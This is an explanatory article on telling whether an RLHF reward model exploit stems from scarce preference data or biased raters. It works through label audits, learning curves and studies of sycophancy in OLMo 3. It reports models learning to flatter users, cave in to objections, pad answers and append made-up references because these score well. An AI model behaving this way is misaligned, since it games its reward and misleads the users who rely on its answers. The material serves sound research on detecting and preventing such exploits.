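# Diagnosing whether a reward model exploit comes from too little preference data or from biased raters

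## Two ways a reward model comes to reward the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer, and gives those answers higher scores. The developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, or generate several answers with it and keep the one that scores best.

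A reward model can give bad answers high scores for two reasons. It may have had too little preference data on similar answers, so its scores for them are guesswork. Or the raters may have consistently preferred the wrong thing, and the model learned their preference correctly. The two cases look alike from the answers and scores alone, and the fix for one does little for the other.

### From comparisons to scores

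Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of such a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources, since political positions change. The rater preferred the second. The reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and the label, but not the rater's reason. The second answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and a rater who just liked long answers would have given the same label.

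Paid workers produce most of the preference data (the pairs with their labels) behind the best-known models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, describes how developer and vendor agree on long written instructions before the labels arrive in weekly batches. Raters often mark their choice on a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. These labels record only which answer the rater preferred, so both answers may be wrong.

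To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that people prefer response $A$ to response $B$ on prompt $x$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference in scores is the log-odds of the preference, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means that 73% prefer $A$, and a difference of 2 means that 88% do. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training minimizes the average of $-\ln \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

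A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these preferences. A reward model can therefore overrate an answer only relative to another answer to the same prompt, and any diagnosis has to compare the two.

### How optimization finds the high scores

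The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ responses from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive its exact effect on the output distribution. If a response scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the model's responses to the same prompt, selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. With $n = 16$, the highest-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

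The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself (the "policy", in the field's vocabulary). Developers rarely maximize the score alone, because the policy would drift towards whatever flaws the reward model has. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

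The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of outputs lies from the old one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The ideal solution has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, which training algorithms only approximate. Scoring one response $d$ higher than another therefore multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{d/\lambda}$.

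That exponential makes small errors matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a hypothetical case in which raters under strain give a fifth of the labels and the strain moves their preferences by 15 percentage points. An overall preference of 50% then becomes 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the gap in scores. Nobody reading through the labels would notice a three-point shift, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it multiplies the policy's odds of giving the favoured kind of response by 3.3.

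An exploit is a kind of output that scores high on the reward model but low by the intended standard, and that becomes common under optimization. The intended standard is the judgement developers want the reward model to reproduce, such as that of a careful rater who has checked the facts. Lambert gives two examples of exploits, long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones and strings of rare tokens that score well by an accident of training. He also lists several sources of error that could produce exploits (a reward model unable to fit the preferences, errors in estimating it, errors in training the policy) and says it is an open question which of them do.

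A bad habit may not have become common through optimization against the reward model, because the policy may have had it beforehand. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On every benchmark, each model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. When most of a behaviour predates preference training, neither a shortage of preference data nor rater bias explains much of it.

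### Splitting the error in two

Suppose the exploit is real and the reward model does score it too high. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $r^*$ for the intended one. Between them goes a third quantity, $r_H$: the reward that the same raters, working under the same instructions, would imply if they gave unlimited labels on every possible output. Then

$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r_H) + (r_H - r^*)$$

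The first term is the gap between what the reward model learned and what its raters prefer. This gap usually comes from data scarcity, in which case more labels from the same raters, collected on the right outputs, would remove it. The second term is rater bias, a consistent difference between what the raters prefer and the intended standard, which would remain even with unlimited labels.

The middle quantity is what Shapira and colleagues call the population optimal reward, an idealization that assumes no sampling noise and no limit on what the reward model can represent. Nobody can observe it for every output, but a developer can estimate it for one kind of output by asking enough raters.

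Their theory also shows that a win rate is an imperfect summary of it. The average log-odds determines which of two groups of responses has the higher average score, so rare heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine of ten responses with some feature beat their rivals 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins 1% of the time. Responses with the feature win 54% of comparisons, but their mean log-odds is about $-0.09$, so a reward model that fitted these preferences perfectly would give them a lower average score than their rivals.

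Data scarcity takes two forms, sampling error and coverage gaps. Sampling error occurs when the preference data include the relevant kind of output, but in so few pairs that the labels misrepresent the raters' preferences by chance. A coverage gap occurs when that kind of output is rare or absent, so the reward model has to extrapolate from similar outputs. Optimization tends to create coverage gaps because it changes the model's outputs while the preference data stay the same. According to Lambert, this is one reason developers try to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are currently training.

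Measures of average error easily miss a coverage gap. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) defines a reward model's estimation error as its expected loss minus that of an optimal reward function, both over the same data distribution. If an output makes up one part in 10,000 of that distribution, the reward model can be badly wrong about it while the average error barely changes. But if a policy has learned to produce that output on every prompt, the mistake affects every response it gives. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives separate error bounds for the case without distribution shift and for a method that reweights the training pairs. Reweighting can make a few relevant pairs count for more, but it can't help if there are no relevant pairs.

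Two further errors belong to the first term, although more data of the same kind may not remove them. One is inherited bias, which comes from the pretrained language model a reward model starts from, not from the raters. The reward model keeps some of that model's leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons and found that they ranked words like "freedom" and "love" differently. The difference shrank with more comparisons, and about 100,000 were enough to close the gap between these two, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that size.

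The second is a response-source confound, in which the models that wrote the chosen responses differ systematically from the models that wrote the rejected ones. Training can then pick up traits of the first group that nobody selected for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's rate of caving in to users' objections rose from 12% to 32% after training on pairs that contained no open sycophancy. Additional pairs from the same two sources will have the same difference.

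In a simulation in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the raters were unbiased because the labels came from an exact Bradley-Terry model, but the learner saw a distorted version of the features on which the labels depended. More comparisons reduced the statistical error but left the effect of a fixed distortion in place, so an error that persists with more data does not necessarily come from biased raters.

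Not every rater mistake is a rater bias. Suppose careful raters prefer some feature 20% of the time, and accidental clicks then flip a random fifth of all labels. The recorded preference becomes 32%, and the gap in scores shrinks from $-1.39$ to $-0.75$. The gap stays negative, as it would at any rate of random flipping below one half. With plenty of data, rater errors make a reward model favour the wrong answer only if they lean in one direction.

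### Made-up references: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy has learned to end its answers with a list of made-up references. Raters who do not look up the references think the answer is well sourced, and they prefer it to an otherwise equal answer without the list 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.405. Raters who do look them up prefer it 20% of the time, a log-odds of $-1.386$. The reward model is meant to reflect the second group's judgments, but its labels came from the first group.

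If the reward model had only such pairs to learn from, its estimate of the gap would have a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$ for $n$ independent comparisons with preference rate $p$. For the raters who do not check, that gives:

| Comparisons | Standard error | 95% of estimates fall between |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 and 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.37 and 0.45 |

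The intended value is $-1.386$, far outside the range in every row. With more labels from these raters, the estimate settles more firmly on the wrong sign. A small dataset is more likely to be right, because the majority goes against the made-up references by chance about 17% of the time with ten comparisons and about 2% of the time with 100. We would therefore expect biased raters to produce an exploit that grows clearer as the dataset grows.

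The table overstates precision because real labels are not independent. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation for preference data. Any such correlation widens the intervals but leaves their centre at 0.405.

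When a policy is trained against this reward with $\lambda = 0.1$, a gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of a made-up list by about 58. If 5% of the starting model's answers had such a list, and nothing else about the answers affected their scores, 75% of the trained policy's answers would have one. The same training under the intended reward would have nearly eliminated these lists.

Change one thing in the story. All the raters check references, but they gave their labels before the policy began inventing any. In the pairs they saw the references were genuine, and answers that had them usually won. The reward model learned that a list of titles and years raises the score, and a made-up list has titles and years too. The policy ends up with exactly the same habit, and this time the labels are fine. A hundred comparisons on the new outputs from the same raters would put the gap near $-1.386$,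 with a standard error of 0.25. (Whether the reward model could then learn to tell invented titles from real ones is a separate matter of its capacity, and also part of the first term.)

Sampling error alone would rarely produce this exploit. When raters check the references, a majority of comparisons would favor the made-up ones in about 6% of samples of five and fewer than 0.1% of samples of twenty. Chance can more easily reverse a close preference. If careful raters preferred a feature 48% of the time, about 31% of samples of 100 comparisons would show a majority for it. When careful raters clearly dislike an output, a coverage gap is a likelier form of data scarcity than sampling error.

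Real data shows a similar pattern. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compared answers from search-equipped language models, votes were positively associated with citations that supported the adjacent claim (coefficient 0.29) and almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (0.27). By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) found a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations on a platform for questions about scientific literature. A later analysis of the same platform, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found that its human judges favoured more diverse citations but fewer overall. Rater bias therefore depends on the raters and the task, so a general rule that people like citations would be a poor guide to the next dataset.

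### What hangs on the diagnosis

An exploit alone does not show whether too little preference data or biased raters caused it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, and shows that weakening the KL penalty amplifies the spurious part. This result holds whichever cause produced the spurious part.

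The same goes for measurements of the reward model's scores. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-n selection then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, which is good evidence that optimization follows the gap in scores. They attribute higher scores for agreement to the raters' preferences, which is correct in their infinite-data setting. But public reward models learned from finite data, so too little data could account for some of that 30–40%.

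Developers can address data scarcity by collecting more labels from their existing raters. They can reduce sampling error with more comparisons of the same kind, but if the data doesn't cover the outputs the policy now produces, they need comparisons on those outputs. Until they have them, they can be cautious about uncertain scores, for instance by raising the KL penalty or discounting responses on which several reward models disagree.

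The remedy for rater bias is to change how raters judge pairs, by telling them to open the references, giving them a tool that looks the references up, allowing more time per pair, or using raters who know the subject. The two persistent errors in the first term need other remedies. A different pretrained model may reduce inherited bias, and having the same models write both the chosen and the rejected responses can help with a response-source confound.

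Mistaking one cause for the other is expensive. Lambert estimates that a small data contract costs about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks. If the raters don't check references, buying more of their labels only teaches the reward model their mistake more precisely. Having experts relabel the old pairs doesn't help either if those pairs contain no made-up references.

A developer who has already spotted an exploit could skip the diagnosis and subtract a penalty from the score whenever the exploit appears. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that keeps training from making sycophancy worse. It works regardless of the cause, but it needs a reliable detector, and they warn that a policy trained against an imperfect one may exploit the detector's errors. A penalty on made-up references would also do nothing about made-up statistics, which the same hurried raters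 would presumably like just as well, so the diagnosis matters most for exploits that nobody has spotted yet.

Six tests help to tell the causes apart, and each answers a narrower question than "which is it?":

- Label audit: in the training pairs where only one response shows the exploit, which response did the raters choose?
- Learning curves: does the exploit's advantage in score shrink or grow as the reward model trains on more of the same data?
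- Ensemble disagreement: do several reward models trained for the same task give the exploited outputs different scores?
- Held-out humans: do fresh raters from the same population, under the same instructions, also prefer the exploited outputs?
- Relabelling: does a judge with more expertise, time, information or tools reverse the original labels?
- Retraining: does the exploit go away when the developers change the suspected cause, and only that, and train the reward model again?

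## Checking whether the training labels favour the exploit

A label audit takes the least work of the six tests because it needs no new labels and no training. The developer names the feature that the policy exploits, writes a detector for it, and runs the detector over both responses in every training pair. If both responses have the feature, or neither does, the label is not evidence of whether raters favour it. The developer therefore looks only at the mixed pairs, in which one response has the feature, and counts how often the raters chose that response.

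With $n$ independently labelled mixed pairs, the 95% margin of error on this win rate is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 percentage points for 100 pairs and 2 points for 2,500. A few lines of code can find bold text or bulleted lists, but detecting padding or agreement with the user requires a language model as judge, and the judge's mistakes become errors in the count.

Published statistics often give only the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have a feature, but these are enough to calculate a lower bound on its win rate. If a fraction $m$ of all pairs are mixed, meaning only one response has the feature, and that response is chosen in a fraction $w$ of them, the two shares differ by $m(2w-1)$. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.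 They found bold text in 7.6% of chosen and 4.5% of rejected responses. At most about 12% of pairs (the sum of the two shares) can be mixed, so the response with bold text was chosen in at least 63% of mixed pairs. The same calculation for lists (38.8% against 31.7%) gives at least 55%.

### Naming the feature

People usually find the feature by reading high-scoring bad answers next to ordinary answers to the same prompts. This works for made-up references, but less well when the bad answers are longer, more formal and more confident at the same time, because the reader has to guess which of these raised the score.

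*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another, without a preset list. To test each proposal, a second language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Across three reward models, 38–48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's, so most plausible explanations failed.

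He and colleagues used 50 response pairs scored by one reward model to draw up a list of six suspected exploits, including padding, formal wording, repeating details from the user's question, and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. These features explain the reward model's scores, whatever their origin, so the developer still has to count labels to find out whether the raters liked the features too.

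### Separating the feature from its companions

A feature can have a high raw win rate because it usually appears with something else that raters prefer. Suppose raters care only about length, and the longer response wins 65% of the time. In 1,000 pairs where only one response has references, that response is the longer one 800 times and the shorter one 200 times. It wins 520 of the first group and 70 of the second, or 59% overall, although the references didn't affect the raters' choices.

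Logistic regression can separate the two. For each pair, set $\phi_i = 1$ if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if $B$ does, and 0 if they are equal. Then fit

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the effect of feature $i$ with the others held constant. In the invented data, length gets a coefficient of 0.62 and references get 0. This works only because some responses with references were shorter than their rivals. If they had always been longer, no regression could have told the two features apart. It is also possible to control for too much. If raters like references because they make an answer look thorough, adding "looks thorough" to the regression will hide a real preference for references.

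The best-known audit of this kind is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's views. A Bayesian version of the regression, which pulls small effects towards zero, then predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data had reached about 72%, which suggests that the 23 features left out little that would help predict the choices.

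No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy. However, their regression estimates one average effect for agreeing with the user, so it does not separate sycophantic agreement from appropriate agreement with a user who is right.

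Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) split the audit on this point in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On 299 test items, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

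| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the pairs that were not tied. But when a moral claim was invalid, the HH-RLHF raters showed only a slight preference for agreement, while the Chatbot Arena users showed their strongest preference for it in those cases. A developer who saw only the overall figures in the first column would conclude that both groups of raters were equally biased.

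Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions, because they choose answers that share their misconceptions. Chatbot Arena's high figure fits this conjecture, since its users judge answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model can learn that agreement itself is rewarded even when the raters are unbiased. If most users in a dataset are right, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement. The problem is then a coverage gap, because the dataset contains too few users who are wrong.

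### How a bias in the labels becomes a habit of the policy

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a slight preference for a feature in the labels, such as a win rate of 55% or 60%, leads a policy to show that feature more often. They first examined how optimizing against a given reward changes the policy, then traced that reward back to the labels.

Take one prompt, and let $g(y) = 1$ if response $y$ has the exploit and 0 if it does not. Ideal training, as before, weights each response by $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Write $\mathbb{E}_0$ for the average over the starting model's responses and $Z = \mathbb{E}_0[w]$ for the average weight. The share of exploited responses was $\mathbb{E}_0[g]$ before training and is $\mathbb{E}_0[g\,w]/Z$ afterwards. The change is

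$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,w]}{Z} - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_0[g]\,\mathbb{E}_0[w]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(g, w)}{Z}$$

So the exploit spreads exactly when responses that show it have a higher average weight than the rest. If $p$ is the starting share of exploited responses, $w_1$ is their average weight and $w_0$ is the average weight of the rest, then the covariance between showing the exploit and weight is $p(1-p)(w_1 - w_0)$. It is zero if the starting model never shows the exploit or always does.

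When the KL penalty is strong, $\lambda$ is large, $w$ is close to $1 + r/\lambda$ and $Z$ is close to 1. The change is then approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average scores of the two groups. Under gentle optimization, only the gap between these averages matters. With the made-up references, which started at 5% of answers and had a score advantage of 0.405, training at $\lambda = 10$ would raise their share to about 5.2%.

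If the raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the labels are unlimited, the learned score difference between any two responses equals the log-odds with which raters prefer one to the other. Averaging over all mixed pairs, which match each exploited response with each clean one, shows that the score gap $\bar r_1 - \bar r_0$ equals the average log-odds in favour of the exploit. Raters who lean towards the exploit in mixed pairs therefore produce a positive gap, which makes the exploit spread. Comparisons between two exploited responses, or between two clean ones, don't enter this average, so the audit can ignore them.

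Average scores can mislead when optimization is strong. Suppose every exploited response scores 1, while 99% of the others score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. The exploit's average score is higher by 0.95. At $\lambda = 1$, the average weights are 2.7 for exploited responses and 2.5 for the others, so the exploit becomes more common. At $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 7.4 and 221, so the exploit becomes less common, because the few responses that score 5 now get most of the weight. If the two groups' scores were swapped, the exploit would have the lower average but would still become more common at $\lambda = 0.5$, and an audit of average preferences would not detect this.

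The formula may also fit the raters badly. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap in scores is at least $B - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $B$ is the average log-odds in mixed pairs, $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted win probabilities, and those probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $B = 0.405$, this bound guarantees a positive gap if the average error is 3 percentage points, but not if it is 4.

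### OLMo 3: a clean audit and a sycophantic model

OLMo 3 is an openly documented language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Blank and colleagues traced how its 7-billion-parameter version became more sycophantic and found nothing in the labels that favoured sycophancy.

The sycophancy test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had initially answered correctly. A simulated user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved the answer wrong, and the sycophancy rate was how often the model switched to a wrong answer. That rate rose from 12% to 32% during the preference-training stage and stayed there through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

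The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO has only an implicit reward, proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely training has made a response. Human raters did not label the pairs. A heuristic labelled about half of them, always choosing the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, over the one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 labelled most of the others by picking between responses from a pool of 23 models.

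Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The chosen response did not give in to a mistaken user in any of these. An AI judge that was not shown which response was chosen then scored how much each response in about 260,000 pairs agreed with the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, chosen responses scored 0.010 lower on average than rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

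A careful rater might have produced much the same labels. A win rate of 10.6% corresponds to log-odds of $-2.1$, so training should have made the model less willing to endorse falsehoods, by the argument about mixed pairs.

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. Blank and colleagues swapped the roles in the heuristic pairs, making the small model's responses the chosen ones, and trained again. The model caved in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% (38% in an appendix) with the original roles. The swap also lowered accuracy on the full set of questions from 58% to 39%, partly because many answers no longer contained a readable choice. This drop cannot explain the low rate of caving in, because the sycophancy test used only questions that the model still answered correctly after the swap.

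The arithmetic of such pairs shows why the sources matter. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and the rejected source would write response $y$. Given two responses, one from each source, the odds that $A$ is the chosen one are $p_C(A)\,p_R(B)$ to $p_C(B)\,p_R(A)$. The logarithm of these odds is $s(A) - s(B)$, with

$$s(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This has the Bradley-Terry form, so the score that best explains the labels is $s$, which rewards whatever the large model does relatively more often than the small one. Qwen3-32B caved in on 13.6% of the test questions and Qwen3-0.6B on 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20. The trained model caved in much more often than either, which makes sense if it learned from the ratio rather than from the large model's own rate.

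Across 15 models trained on different pairs of sources, the logarithm of that ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy. A second model family gave a similar result. The official version of Tülu 3, trained on responses that GPT had compared, became slightly less sycophantic in preference training. When Blank and colleagues replaced its pairs with ones that set a Qwen3-32B response against a Qwen3-0.6B response, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

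The researchers could not identify which preference pairs caused the sycophancy. One method compares the model's internal activations for the two responses in each pair, then ranks the pairs by how closely that difference resembles the change that training caused. In earlier work on another unwanted behaviour, deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs removed 63% of the behaviour. Here, deleting 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. The amount of data mattered more than the selection. Random subsets of the heuristic pairs produced sycophancy rates of 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000. The signal seems to lie in small differences spread over the whole dataset, and nobody has identified what they are.

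The study is limited as evidence about reward models because it covers only DPO on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one kind of sycophancy, and labels from a heuristic or an AI judge. Six other training methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy, but none trains a separate reward model. The derivation of $s$ does not depend on DPO, so a separate reward model would have the same best fit to the heuristic pairs. Human raters weaken the confound because they sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, but they do not remove it if stronger models both write better answers and cave in more. Blank and colleagues give this explanation for the smaller rise to 21% from the GPT-judged pairs alone.

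It helps to audit the models that wrote the responses as well as the labels. A developer can run the test for the exploit on each model, average the results twice, weighting first by how many chosen responses each model supplied and then by how many rejected ones, and compare the two averages. This takes some computing time but no further human labels.

### A few hundred biased pairs

In OLMo 3, the behaviour appeared even though the training labels did not favour it. A developer who checks too few labels can also miss a bias that is causing the exploit.

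Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every pair in which a response used the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 further pairs that differed only in the format.

| Biased pairs added | Win rate of lists | Win rate of bold text |
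|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

For lists, biased pairs produced most of the effect when they made up only 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs in a dataset of this size. A random sample of 500 training pairs would contain none of them about half the time. Even at 0.70%, a sample of 500 would contain three or four on average, too few for a useful win rate. The detector should therefore run over the whole dataset, where it would have found the biased pairs immediately because the response with the format won every one.

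The experiment overstates how fragile the labels usually are, because it removed every other example of the format and left nothing to offset the biased pairs. In a dataset where lists appear in a third of responses and win about half their comparisons, 100 biased pairs would have much less effect.

In the first row, bold text won 57.5% of the test pairs even though the reward model had never seen a bold response in preference training. With 200 pairs, that is only about two standard errors above an even split, so it may be chance. If the preference is real, labels on bold text cannot have caused it.

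### What each result allows a developer to conclude

The audit is much more informative if the developer separates mixed pairs in which the feature is good by the intended standard from those in which it is bad. For reference lists, the developer would look up a sample and count the genuine and made-up ones separately.

| Result in the mixed pairs | Conclusion | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The feature wins where it is bad | The labels support the exploit, and more labels from the same raters will probably support it too | A correlated feature that the regression left out |
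| The feature wins, but only where it is good | The raters judged these pairs well, and the model extended their preference too far | Rater bias on bad versions that the data lack |
| The feature loses where it is bad, in many pairs | A direct preference of the raters for the feature is an unlikely cause | A response-source confound, inherited bias, or a new version of the exploit |
| Very few mixed pairs contain the bad version | No verdict on the raters, and a coverage gap becomes more likely | Rater bias, or a handful of influential pairs |

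An audit that finds the labels favour the exploit comes closest to diagnosing rater bias, but only in the first row of the table. If the audit finds no such preference, that doesn't show that the exploit comes from too little data. OLMo 3 belongs in the third row, and adding more preference pairs of the same kind made its exploit worse.

A further check is to compare the size of the raters' preference with the reward model's score advantage. If raters prefer the response with the feature in 60% of mixed pairs, that corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.4. If the reward model gives exploited outputs an advantage of 3 over otherwise similar answers, the raters' preference accounts for only a small part of that advantage.

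## Learning curves over the amount of preference data

The raters' own preference may explain part of an exploit's score advantage. A learning curve tests whether more data of the same kind would shrink the rest. The developer trains reward models on increasing amounts of preference data and plots the exploit's score advantage against the number of comparisons, $M$.

A falling learning curve suggests too little data, and a flat or rising one suggests a systematic problem such as rater bias, but either inference can be wrong. In the most informative experiment so far, the labels contained no rater bias, yet the reward models improved so slowly with more data that the curve could be mistaken for flat.

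### Running the experiment

The developer shuffles the pairs and cuts subsets of increasing size, such as 1/64 of the data, 1/32, and so on up to the whole, with each subset containing all the smaller ones. Without the shuffle, a new vendor or a change of instructions halfway through collection would look like an effect of quantity. Doubling the size at each step limits the compute, because all the smaller runs together use fewer comparisons than the largest one. Three to five repetitions, each with its own shuffle and random seed, show how much the results vary by chance. At the full size, every repetition trains on the same pairs, so the spread there understates the uncertainty.

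All the reward models should start from the same pretrained model, with training settings that suit the amount of data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much settings can matter when pretraining small language models. The researchers saw no regular relation between scale and loss when they tried only 4 configurations at each scale, but they got an accurate one when they tried 256.

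The developer then optimizes against every reward model at the same strength, using the same $n$ for best-of-n selection or stopping reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Using the same KL penalty coefficient $\lambda$ does not put the same pressure on every policy, because a reward model trained on little data tends to give all responses similar scores, and the scores spread out as it learns from more. Suppose all score differences quadruple, so the exploit's advantage rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Both reward models rank the responses in the same order, but at $\lambda = 0.1$, training would multiply the exploit's odds by 2.7 with the first and by 55 with the second.

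The plot should include both the exploit rate, which is the share of optimized responses that show the exploit, and the exploit's score advantage on a fixed set of test pairs, such as the same answers with and without a made-up reference list. The rate alone is not enough because it can barely change even when the advantage falls substantially. For example, if 5% of the starting model's answers have such a list and $\lambda = 0.1$, reducing the score advantage from 1.5 to 0.8 only lowers the exploit rate from almost 100% to 99%.

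Held-out accuracy is a poor way to tell whether an exploit comes from too little preference data or from biased raters. Pairs that show the exploit may be too rare to affect the average. The held-out labels also come from the same raters as the training labels, so a reward model that learns the raters' mistake scores higher.

It also helps to plot the overall quality of the optimized responses, judged by the intended standard. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the researchers trained a new reward model on data that targeted the exploits they had found. Optimizing against it produced mostly different exploits, and quality again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept increasing. If they had plotted only the original exploits, the retraining would have looked successful.

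### Fitting a curve with a floor

The usual choice is a power law with a floor:

$$A(M) = c + a\,M^{-b}$$

Here $A$ is the score advantage or the exploit rate, $a$ and $b$ describe the part that more data removes, and $c$ is what would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. When $A$ is the score advantage, $c$ should equal the raters' average log-odds if the data cover the exploit and the reward model can represent the raters' preferences. For the made-up references, that is 0.405 if the raters do not check them and $-1.386$ if they do.

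The value at which the curve levels off therefore matters more than the curve's direction. If the exploit's score advantage falls from 1.5 to 0.6 and is leveling off toward 0.4, more data is reducing the exploit, but no amount will eliminate it. A falling curve also does not establish that too little data caused the exploit, since a tendency inherited from the pretrained model can fade with more comparisons too.

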